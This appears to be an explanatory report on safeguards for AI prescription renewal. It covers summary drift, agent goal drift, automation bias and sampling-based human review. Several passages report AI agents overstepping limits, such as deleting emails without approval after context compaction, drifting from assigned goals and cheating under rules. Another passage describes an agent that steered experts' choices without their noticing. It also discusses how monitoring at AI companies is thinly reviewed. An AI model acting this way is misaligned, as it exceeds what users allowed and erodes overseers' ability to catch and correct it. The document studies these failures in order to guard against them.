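| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
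| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% |

The damage slowed over time but didn't stop. In a longer test of 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7%. Early results also didn't reliably predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, but after 20, GPT-5 scored 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1%.

Unlike in the simple drift calculation, most of the damage came from a few large errors, which Laban and colleagues define as a loss of at least ten points in one round trip. For the three best models, these errors caused 81% to 86% of the total loss. Someone who compared every version with the previous one would therefore catch most of the damage. Even if those comparisons had caught every large error, small errors would still have lowered these models' scores by roughly three to five points over 20 edits, and only a comparison with the original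 limits that loss.

Newer models do much better. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later, and models released since then may do better again. The edits were also much harder than a renewal, which requires no restructuring. With documents of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4%. Even so, a language model should not retype a drug name and a dose, because ordinary software can copy them without error and even a small risk is unnecessary.

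### When the reason changes but the terms do not

Suppose a physician writes, "Trial of a beta blocker for suspected angina. Stop if the exercise test is normal." Angina is chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. An AI that keeps a short summary of each case might shorten this to "beta blocker for suspected angina" and, one renewal later, to "beta blocker for angina." The drug and dose still match the original, but the trial has become a settled treatment and the instruction to stop is gone. At the next renewal, the AI asks whether the patient still has angina, and nobody looks up the exercise test.

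*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of coding agents, explains that a summary is a new text in another voice, so it can change what seems settled and how much caution seems necessary. The agent also can't tell from the summary what is missing. *KVMem* (2026) expresses this as C(H₁) = C(H₂) with H₁ ≠ H₂, meaning that two different histories can have the same summary. For example, the records of a patient with confirmed angina and one whose test nobody checked may both be summarized as "beta blocker for angina."

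Much of the evidence comes from *context compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, the software replaces the earlier text with a summary, which the model usually writes.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. When the user then sent a message such as "continue," the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

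The researchers then placed similar instructions in long conversations and research tasks. On average, the summaries kept 17% of these instructions. Most of the summarizing models were fairly small, but results for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini also varied widely, from 6.7% to 98% depending on the type of task.

Agents lose more of their instructions when they summarize repeatedly. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The agent writes each summary from the one before, so nothing restores a rule once it has been dropped. Part of the increase may reflect the mix of models, because the later summaries come mostly from the models that summarize most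 often.

GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, the newer GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out only 0.51. This suggests better models can reduce the problem, though three models are too few to establish a trend. Losing the rules did not explain the cheating in this experiment, because the cheating began before the first summary.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. Summarizing once preserved 81% of the users' 269 instructions. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the task, and that prohibitions get lost because they are needed only to continue it correctly.

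This pattern is bad for renewals because the instructions most at risk resemble the conditions on a decision, such as "stop if the test is normal." If each summary had a 63% chance of keeping such an instruction, as in those sessions, the chance that it remained after four summaries would be 0.63⁴, or about 16%. Actual retention might be higher, since a case file for one prescription is much shorter than a coding session. In one setting that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested, retention reached about 90% when the text was a tenth as long. Even at 90% per renewal, only about 12% of conditions would remain after 20 renewals.

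Summaries can add information as well as lose it. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that an agent cannot tell which entries in a summary are established facts and which are guesses by the model that wrote it. The study traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Reasons can be compared with the original just as prices can. The paper's remedy is to check every entry against the original evidence and remove those without support.

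*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through long chains of translation and found that small changes in phrasing and fact built up. Restrictive instructions and a lower *temperature*, which makes a model's word choices less random, reduced the distortion but did not remove it. Storing instructions separately works better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a tool that extracts instructions from the conversation and attaches them to each summary, which raised retention above 90%. A renewal system can do better still by storing the physician's own words once and showing them to the AI at every renewal.

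### When past renewals guide later ones

Suppose an AI has renewed a patient's prescription eight times and can see its record of those renewals when the ninth request arrives. If it approved most of them by following the earlier ones, the eight approvals add little to the physician's original judgment as evidence that a ninth is right.

Research on *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal, shows how strongly a record of past actions can influence a model. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions set a goal, such as maximizing profit, while news stories and emails over 30 simulated quarters pushed toward a competing goal, such as cutting emissions. All four models drifted to some degree, although the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its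 goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Stating the goal more forcefully reduced the drift. The researchers found signs that the agents increasingly copied patterns in their own record as it grew.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, and with the older GPT-4o-mini. All except GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift over 30 quarters.

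The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 quarters and had each newer model continue from its record for ten more. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, even though the original goal was still in their instructions. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognized the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. The effect varied with the setting, and a similar test in a simulated emergency room gave only preliminary support. These models are about a year old, and later ones may resist drift better.

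For renewals, the takeover result matters more than the 30-quarter result, because an AI that inherits a chain of renewals is in much the same position as a model in the takeover. A company that replaces its renewal AI with a better model may not get rid of the old one's drift. In a longer variant of the experiment, many models invested new money in line with the right goal but left old decisions in force by failing to sell holdings bought for the earlier goal.

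*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this kind of drift is hard to spot as it happens because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), there is no accepted way to tell drift from sensible adaptation. Drift is easier to identify in renewals because the original decision is on record and the AI has no authority to adapt it, so any difference beyond the agreed limits counts as drift.

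An AI may also learn from renewals for other patients. Many agents store past cases and look up similar ones to use as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. Each started with a small set of stored cases, then worked through more than a thousand new ones. The results for two of the agents show how much the choice of examples matters.

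| What the agent adds to its examples | Success at planning a car's path | Accuracy on questions about health records |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5% | 16.9% |
| All of its own past results | 32.5% | 13.0% |
| Results that another model approves | 37.0% | 31.4% |
| Results that match the correct answer | 50.9% | 38.9% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that learned nothing, because they copied their own mistakes and then stored the copies. For the third agent, which detects network attacks, the choice of what to store made little difference. The best results depended on knowing the correct answer, which the researchers used in place of careful human review. A renewal system rarely has that answer available. If nobody complains after a renewal, the AI may record a success even though the patient no longer needs the drug.

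Deleting a bad example does not necessarily remove its effect. An agent may draw a rule from past cases, act on it, and later draw the same rule from the resulting cases. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. They compared agents that stored such rules with agents that worked out new guidance from the raw records for each task and then discarded it. The agents that discarded their guidance did better in all four settings where the two were compared, by 3 to 28 percentage points. All the agents used open-weight models. The raw records can still carry an old mistake forward, so this approach reduces error reproduction but does not eliminate it.

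Stored examples can also keep influencing an agent after a correction. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that an outdated memory can affect an agent's answer even when the agent recognizes the newer one.

Changes that enter through training last longest. If a developer trains each new version of a renewal AI on the previous version's decisions, unusual cases may disappear. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows this with a simple text model trained repeatedly on its own output, in which rare words and phrases vanish first. For renewals, the equivalent might be an unusual reason to escalate. Suppose that reason occurs in one case in 1,000, and each version learns from 1,000 decisions sampled from the previous version's. The next version's sample has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no example of it. A model that only copies its examples would then never escalate for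 that reason again.

Keeping human decisions in the training data helps, but it matters how the developer does it. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves for a simplified model that if each round trains only on output from the last one, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the typical error grows with the square root, like the random errors calculated earlier. If each round keeps all the earlier data, the error stays below a fixed limit. Replacing only part of the data each round is weaker protection. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, the share replaced determines how fast variety disappears but not where the process ends. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a small language model predicted text better after repeated retraining when 10% of the original data was kept, but notes that results depend on which real data remain.

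Drift through examples or training is the hardest kind to find by auditing individual renewals, because every drug and dose may match the original record even though the AI's standard for deciding when to renew has changed. An auditor could measure this drift by keeping a fixed set of cases that physicians have judged and running every new version of the AI on them. The set should include many cases with rare reasons to escalate, since the AI is likely to stop escalating for those reasons first.

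### Whether exact copying solves the problem

If software copies the original record exactly and an AI can change only the end date, the terms cannot drift. A dose of 50 mg is still 50 mg after 40 renewals, and designers have little reason to accept a weaker safeguard for a prescription.

But somebody still has to interpret the words. Suppose the record reads "renew while the patient is stable." One version of the AI may take "stable" to mean that the patient's blood pressure has stayed within a certain range, while its successor may take it to mean that the patient reports no problems. The successor would then renew prescriptions that the earlier version would have escalated, even though the text hasn't changed.

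The experiments partly support this worry. In the stock-trading tests, some models drifted from their goal even though it stayed in the instructions word for word. Menon and colleagues traced part of the problem to ambiguity. GPT-5-mini kept fully to its goal only when the instructions explicitly said that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve that goal. Repeating an instruction isn't always enough either. In the email experiment, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions when the user restated the rule after compaction. *MemSyco-Bench* gives a milder example, in which an agent remembers that a user finds cooking for a date overwhelming and suggests a relaxed cooking class.

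As with the bridge closure, the person who makes the original decision can prevent some of this by setting the test in advance, such as two blood pressure readings below a stated level in the past month. Medical judgments that don't fit such a rule are a good reason to escalate.

Exact copying also doesn't correct premises that have become false. Hospital notes are a useful comparison because clinicians often copy yesterday's text into today's note. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, analyzed 60,127 notes from one American intensive care unit. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of notes by residents (doctors in training) rose from 42% to 56%.

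One reviewer then compared the copied text in 173 residents' notes with test results, orders and medication records. The reviewer found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes contained at least one. Most were omissions, such as a plan that left out a current antibiotic. Another 58 were outdated statements. One resident had copied a statement that a patient was improving and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, although the patient had since worsened and the team had restarted it.

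The total number of errors did not rise with the length of the hospital stay. Out-of-date statements were more common in longer stays and in notes with more copied text, but both links were weak. Exact copying would produce roughly this pattern, because it adds no new mistakes to a sentence but leaves it in place after the patient's condition has changed. The study did not check the text that residents typed themselves, so it cannot show whether copying causes more errors than writing new text.

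Unlike a renewal system, a hospital has a clinician who is supposed to read and correct the note each day, but clinicians do not always do so. Respondents in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* admitted forgetting to update copied text, especially in hectic settings, and one faculty member objected to clinicians signing notes they had not reviewed thoroughly.

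## What happens to human review as renewals accumulate

Suppose a physician checks 40 AI renewals each working day, and one renewal in 200 is wrong. The physician will come across a wrong one about once a week. If the developer improves the AI until only one renewal in 2,000 is wrong, the physician will come across one about every ten weeks. Fewer patients will receive a bad renewal, but the physician will find it harder to stay alert for the next one.

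Human review is the main safeguard against mistakes that a check against the original record would miss, such as a false premise that nobody wrote down. Because the AI is usually right, people come to trust it and their review tends to weaken.

### Why people miss rare errors

People searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates in experiments have risen from 10% to 30–40% or more when researchers changed only how often the target appeared. Training offers little protection, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) notes that radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. It also cites an older experiment with simulated baggage, in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags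 containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Boredom seems to be part of the explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analyzed data from 60 people who each looked for a T among L shapes in 1,420 trials. The T appeared in 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. In a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked afterward whether the person had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in accuracy between rare and common targets.

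People also start to demand stronger evidence before they report a rare target. Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which this happened mainly when people were told after each case whether they were right. Without that feedback, the shift was often weaker or absent, and in some sorting tasks people began to count more things as targets. Physicians who review renewals rarely learn which approvals were mistakes, so some may start to query harmless details instead. Reading a case file also differs from finding a letter on a screen, so the miss rates from these experiments are only a rough guide.

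A more accurate AI can still leave patients safer overall, even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% while the share of errors that the reviewer misses rises from 10% to 40%. In 1,000 renewals, the AI's errors fall tenfold, from 50 to 5, but the errors that the reviewer misses fall only from 5 to 2.

### How approval becomes a habit

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and to discount evidence against its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. People may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem that the system did not flag. A physician does both when approving a renewal that the AI wrongly recommended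 and missing a new diagnosis that it did not flag.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files, which produced a large record of how people approve requests. In March, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts and described an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. By August the figure was 97% (Vonk, *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The same users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they had not stopped judging its work altogether. Renewing a prescription is more like answering a permission prompt, which interrupts work already under way, than reviewing a plan, which means deciding what should happen next.

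A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式*, describes a more direct test, in which Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, an obviously dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), regardless of how long the session had lasted.

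The testers had little to lose from a bad command, and Anthropic was about to make the classifier the default, so it had a stake in how the comparison came out. The decline within a session is still hard to explain unless people were reading the prompts less carefully.

Specialists can also follow bad advice on work they know well. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an older trial by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but a wrong suggestion still left them wrong more than half the time.

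Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. The survey suggests that many other participants had no incentive to check the AI properly, but a physician whose license is at stake does have one.

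That incentive helps only if the reviewer also has time. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, discuss a US DOGE Service proposal to have AI draft repeals of federal regulations, with 12 minutes of human review for each draft. They argue that an agency working this way would have abandoned its legal duty to deliberate.

### The handoff paper and its 86% figure

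The companies that build AI face the same problem on a much larger scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., November 2026), by researchers at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes how these companies are delegating their own research and development to AI agents. The paper calls this process *handoff*. Agents take over the work, then the review of that work, and eventually the decisions about what to build and release. People still make most of the major decisions, but they now review very little of the work directly.

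OpenAI's published figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions went to human review. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues point out that an incident producing 5,000 flags would take about 100 weeks to clear at that pace, although reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency.

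Pistillo and colleagues argue, "Formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision." As evidence, they cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent favored 86% of the time. The agents in their paper do far more than renew decisions, but this argument applies directly to renewals.

In the original trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices about method and then recommend whether to expand the program or end it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, which included measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and counting all farms equally or weighting them by production. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which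 option the agent would argue for on each choice.

They followed the agent 86% of the time on the four choices about method, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Both options were defensible each time, so the figure measures how much the agent influenced people, not how often they accepted a mistake.

The result was weaker for the final recommendation, which most resembles the approvals that concern Pistillo and colleagues. The agent's preference shifted that choice by an estimated 17 percentage points, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent may still have influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the four preferences assigned to the agent for those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An AI that chooses which facts to collect about a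 patient, and how to summarize them, could similarly determine much of a physician's answer before asking for it.

Participants often did not acknowledge this influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Reviewers' own accounts are therefore a poor measure of how much they relied on an AI.

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, describes the trial's limits. The agent had instructions to take a side, the data were synthetic, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. An agent without such instructions still picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so an ordinary agent might push every user in the same direction.

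The Chinese outlet ITHome (IT之家) reported in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of analyses done without the AI agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. Taking AI away from reviewers altogether could therefore cause more mistakes than it prevents.

### Whether reviewers keep their skills

A reviewer also needs practice at the judgment under review. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers that had started using AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced the AI and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

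Spotting a polyp is a visual skill that may fade faster than knowledge of drugs. A physician who reviews AI renewals for an hour and then sees patients all day will keep using that knowledge. The risk to skill is greater for someone who only reviews renewals, and greatest for a new physician who has never handled routine ones without AI.

Expertise seems to affect how people check an AI's work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals who used the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent had done, but completed less. The study did not follow anyone over time, so it does not show that using AI weakens this skill.

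### Two questions a reviewer can ask

A physician reviewing a patient who has taken a sleeping pill every night for three years may ask "Should this continue?", find no side effects or complaints, and so see no reason to stop. If asked "Would we choose this today?", the same physician might recommend therapy for insomnia instead of a pill. The physician needs a reason to prescribe the pill only when answering the second question.

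Asking whether to continue gives an advantage to whatever is already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser named this effect *status quo bias* in 1988, after experiments in which people chose an option more often when the researchers described it as the existing arrangement. Defaults have a similar effect. In an online experiment that Johnson and Goldstein published in 2003, 42% of participants agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82% when they had to opt out. When they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed.

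The 79% is the most useful figure for renewals. Most people already favored donation, so making it the default changed little, whereas making non-donation the default changed a great deal. By the same reasoning, renewing by default does little harm when the physician would prescribe the drug again anyway. It matters for the minority of prescriptions that a review is meant to find, which are those nobody would start today.

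An existing dose may also influence a physician who is trying to judge the case afresh. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which real estate agents valued a property after seeing an asking price that researchers had manipulated. The price swayed the agents as much as it did students. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly insisted they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

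AI could strengthen this preference for what already exists. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, summarizes Schrage's argument that an agent perfectly aligned with what someone previously wanted can quietly lock them into it. An AI authorized only to continue past human decisions is designed in a way that creates this tendency.

However, there are good reasons to favor an existing treatment. Three years without side effects are evidence that a drug suits the patient, and stopping some drugs is dangerous. A fair version of the second question therefore includes the patient's history and the risks of changing treatment, and omits only the assumption that the treatment should continue unless someone objects.

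A review form can show the reviewer the patient's condition, test results and history of side effects, have them write down what treatment they would recommend, and only then show the request to renew. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so an organization would probably do it for a sample of cases or for the fresh decisions that the next section covers.

### What a sample can find

Once an organization stops reviewing every renewal, its chance of noticing a problem depends on the size of the sample. If each renewal has a probability *e* of being wrong, a reviewer who checks *n* of them and recognizes every error finds at least one with probability

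1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose the AI makes 1,000 renewals a month and 0.5% are wrong. The table also shows what happens if the reviewer misses 40% of the errors in the sample, as people can when errors are rare.

| Renewals reviewed each month | Chance of finding an error, perfect reviewer | Chance of finding an error, reviewer who misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 14% |
| 100 | 39% | 26% |
| 250 | 71% | 53% |

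In the last phase of its pilot, Utah plans to sample 5–10% of renewals each month, which corresponds to the first two rows. In most months, reviewers would find no bad renewals even though about five patients had received one.

Sampling is more likely to find an error over a longer period. A perfect reviewer who checks 50 renewals every month for a year has a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the AI would have made about 60 errors by then, and only about three of them would be in the sample. Sampling can reveal that a system has a problem, but it does little for patients whose renewals aren't sampled.

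Many decisions also go years without human review. If reviewers pick 5% of renewals at random in each 90-day cycle, 54% of continuing decisions (0.95¹²) will still be unreviewed after 12 cycles, or about three years. With a 10% sample, 28% will be. Random selection wastes some effort because it can pick the same decision more than once. If reviewers instead worked through the whole list at 5% per cycle, 40% would remain unreviewed after 12 cycles and none after 20.

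In the earlier model of stale decisions, 2% of valid decisions go stale in each cycle. Suppose the only check is a review of a random 5% sample each cycle. If the reviewer ends every stale decision in the sample, about 39% of the decisions in force are stale in the long run. If the reviewer ends only a quarter of the stale decisions in the sample, just 1.25% of all stale decisions are removed per cycle, and the stale share rises towards 100%.

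A clean record is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors, the usual 95% upper limit on the error rate is still about 1.2%. At that rate, they would have about a 5% chance of finding no errors, because 0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of reviews, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews without an error.

If errors were independent, an error rate of 1.2% per renewal would give a patient with 12 renewals about a 13% chance of receiving at least one bad one. The calculation also assumes that reviewers miss nothing and that the AI stays the same. A new version of the AI needs new reviews, because 250 clean results from the old version may not apply to it.

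### Why high concordance can mislead

The concordance rate, which is how often reviewers agree with the AI, rises both when the AI makes fewer mistakes and when reviewers catch fewer of them. If the AI is wrong with probability *e* and reviewers catch a share *d* of its errors, the concordance rate is 1 − *ed*, assuming reviewers never reject a correct renewal. The table assumes the AI is wrong 5% of the time.

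| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Concordance rate | Errors missed per 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.5% | 5 |
| 50% | 97.5% | 25 |
| 20% | 99.0% | 40 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 45 |

An AI scores higher when its reviewer misses more of its mistakes. Utah required Legion Health to score above 98%, and then above 99%. By those standards, this AI would fail if a careful physician reviewed it and pass if the physician caught only a tenth of its mistakes. An AI that was wrong only 1% of the time would score 99.1% with the careful physician. If the less careful physician reviewed the first AI and the careful one reviewed the second, a regulator who saw only the scores would rank the worse AI higher.

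Seeing an AI's answer changes what people produce. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence of this from data annotation and from real sessions with coding agents. The physician and the AI may also agree on a wrong answer because both lack the same information, such as a recent kidney test.

Low concordance between physicians and the AI is more informative than high concordance. If physicians often reject renewals, either the AI is making mistakes or the physicians are using different standards from it, and somebody should find out which. High concordance is useful when there is separate evidence that the reviewers would have noticed an error.

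### What can make review stronger

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue in a military context that passive monitoring is insufficient and that organizations should enforce review cycles. But reviewers can still treat a compulsory review as a formality, as many users did with the permission prompts in Claude Code, so how reviewers reach their decisions matters as much as how often they review.

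One approach is *blind second review*, in which another physician judges the case without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first physician's answer. If each physician independently misses 40% of errors, both miss only 16%. But people with the same training and the same incomplete record will miss many of the same errors. A similar overlap may have occurred in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, where the classifier let 116 commands through and the testers stopped only six of those (5%), a lower share than they stopped overall.

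The second reviewer needs to work separately from the first. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes an older set of seven experiments on finding rare targets. Having two people search together did not improve detection.

Blind review can also help estimate how many errors both physicians missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors in a set of cases, the other finds 10, and six are the same. The second physician found half of the first one's errors, so those 10 are probably about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of about 20. Together they found 16, so they missed about four. If both tend to miss the same errors, the number missed is higher.

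Planted test cases measure reviewers more directly. An organization adds renewals with known errors to the queue, counts how many the reviewers reject, and prevents any from reaching a pharmacy. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this for AI companies. They note that US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds, and that clinical laboratories must process samples with known results that the laboratories aren't told. They found no comparable public test of the people who review AI agents.

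Test cases make a concordance rate easier to interpret. If physicians reject 60% of the planted errors and 1% of real renewals, the AI's true error rate is probably nearer 1.7% (1% ÷ 0.6), assuming that the planted errors resemble real ones and the physicians' rejections are correct. The organization needs enough test cases for this to work, because a 60% catch rate based on 12 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Results may also be too favorable, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

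Test cases are less convincing as a way to keep reviewers attentive. Only one of the seven older experiments improved detection. It inserted short bursts in which targets were common and gave people feedback on their answers, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. An organization would also have to add about 106 bad renewals to a queue of 1,000 to raise the error rate from 0.5% to 10%, and even at 10%, people can miss 40% of targets.

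Reviewers can also decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the measures that reduced over-reliance in earlier research, though *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people like such designs less than easier ones. Deciding first addresses a weakness in the farming trial, where in 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position.

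However, deciding first does not fully protect a reviewer's judgment. According to KIberblick, participants who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Some of them may have switched because the agent made a good argument. A renewal system should therefore save the physician's first answer, calculate concordance from it, and send disagreements to another physician instead of asking the first one to reconsider.

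*Trusting the Tool* reports that an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when the output is easy to check compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer who checks a renewal afterward may do better with a dated test result than with a persuasive paragraph about why the drug is still suitable.

These methods take time, so organizations also need to choose which cases to review. Suppose the AI can flag a quarter of its renewals as riskier, and that quarter contains 80% of the errors. With 1,000 renewals and an overall error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer who catches every error in the cases they check would have a 55% chance of finding at least one in 50 flagged cases, compared with 22% in 50 random cases.

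But reviewers who see only flagged cases never learn what the AI fails to flag. The review at AI companies that Pistillo and colleagues describe has this weakness. Splitting the 50 reviews into 30 flagged cases and 20 random ones lowers the chance of finding an error from 55% to about 44%, but it gives reviewers some chance of finding a kind of error that the AI does not recognize as a risk.

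## Expiry dates, renewal limits and fresh human decisions

When people review only a sample of renewals, some decisions go unseen for years. A *renewal limit* prevents this by capping how many times the AI may renew a decision before a person has to make a *fresh decision*, which means judging the case on present facts as if nobody had decided it yet. The table lists the limit and the six other safeguards that work alongside it, in roughly the order they apply to a renewal.

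| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A decision continues because nobody thought about it | The AI renews everything on time |
| Written premises | A listed premise has become false | Nobody listed the premise, or the AI has no data on it |
| Check against the original | The terms have drifted | The terms match, but the decision is stale |
| Events that force escalation | A known warning sign appears, such as a hospital stay | The change produces no signal that reaches the AI |
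| Renewal limit | A chain runs for years without human judgment | Something goes wrong before the limit |
| Fresh decision | An unlisted premise has failed, or a better option exists | The person is hurried or poorly informed |
| Revocation | Somebody discovers a problem in the middle of a term | Nobody discovers it, or an order is already on its way |

An expiry date works only if something stops when the date passes. Software should reject an expired prescription rather than just send a reminder, which a busy clinic can overlook.

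A premise is easiest to check if the physician records the fact itself, where the AI can look it up, how old the evidence may be, and what to do if the fact is false or missing. For a drug that the kidneys clear, the entry might read "kidney function above this level; laboratory result; under 12 months old; otherwise escalate." The instruction to escalate stops the AI from treating a missing result as a good one.

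Escalation can happen before the renewal date. If a patient is admitted to the hospital at a random point in a 90-day term, an AI that checks for admissions only at renewal will find out 45 days later on average, while an alert from the hospital could reach it the same day. The list of escalation events should use plain facts, such as "any hospital admission", rather than phrases that require judgment, such as "a serious change in health".

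A renewal limit has to count all of a patient's renewals of a medicine, across every service. Otherwise a patient could use up three renewals with one company and start again with another, as Utah's two overlapping antidepressant pilots might allow. Only a fresh decision should reset the count. If a physician's quick approval of a single renewal also reset it, renewals could continue for years on quick approvals alone.

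Revocation lets a physician stop a treatment before its term ends, for example after a safety warning. Bucci and Lu point out that somebody may revoke a permission while an agent is acting on it, so an organization has to decide beforehand whether actions already under way may finish. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent may retry an operation without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. For a prescription, the cancellation has to reach the pharmacy as well as the AI. American electronic prescribing has a cancellation message, CancelRx, but not every clinic and pharmacy uses it. A physician also can't revoke a renewal they don't know about, and Utah's workflow has no step for telling the original prescriber.

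### Three renewals, then a person

Suppose prescriptions last 90 days and the AI may renew each one three times. The physician prescribes on day 0, the AI can renew on days 90, 180 and 270, and a person has to make a fresh decision on day 360.

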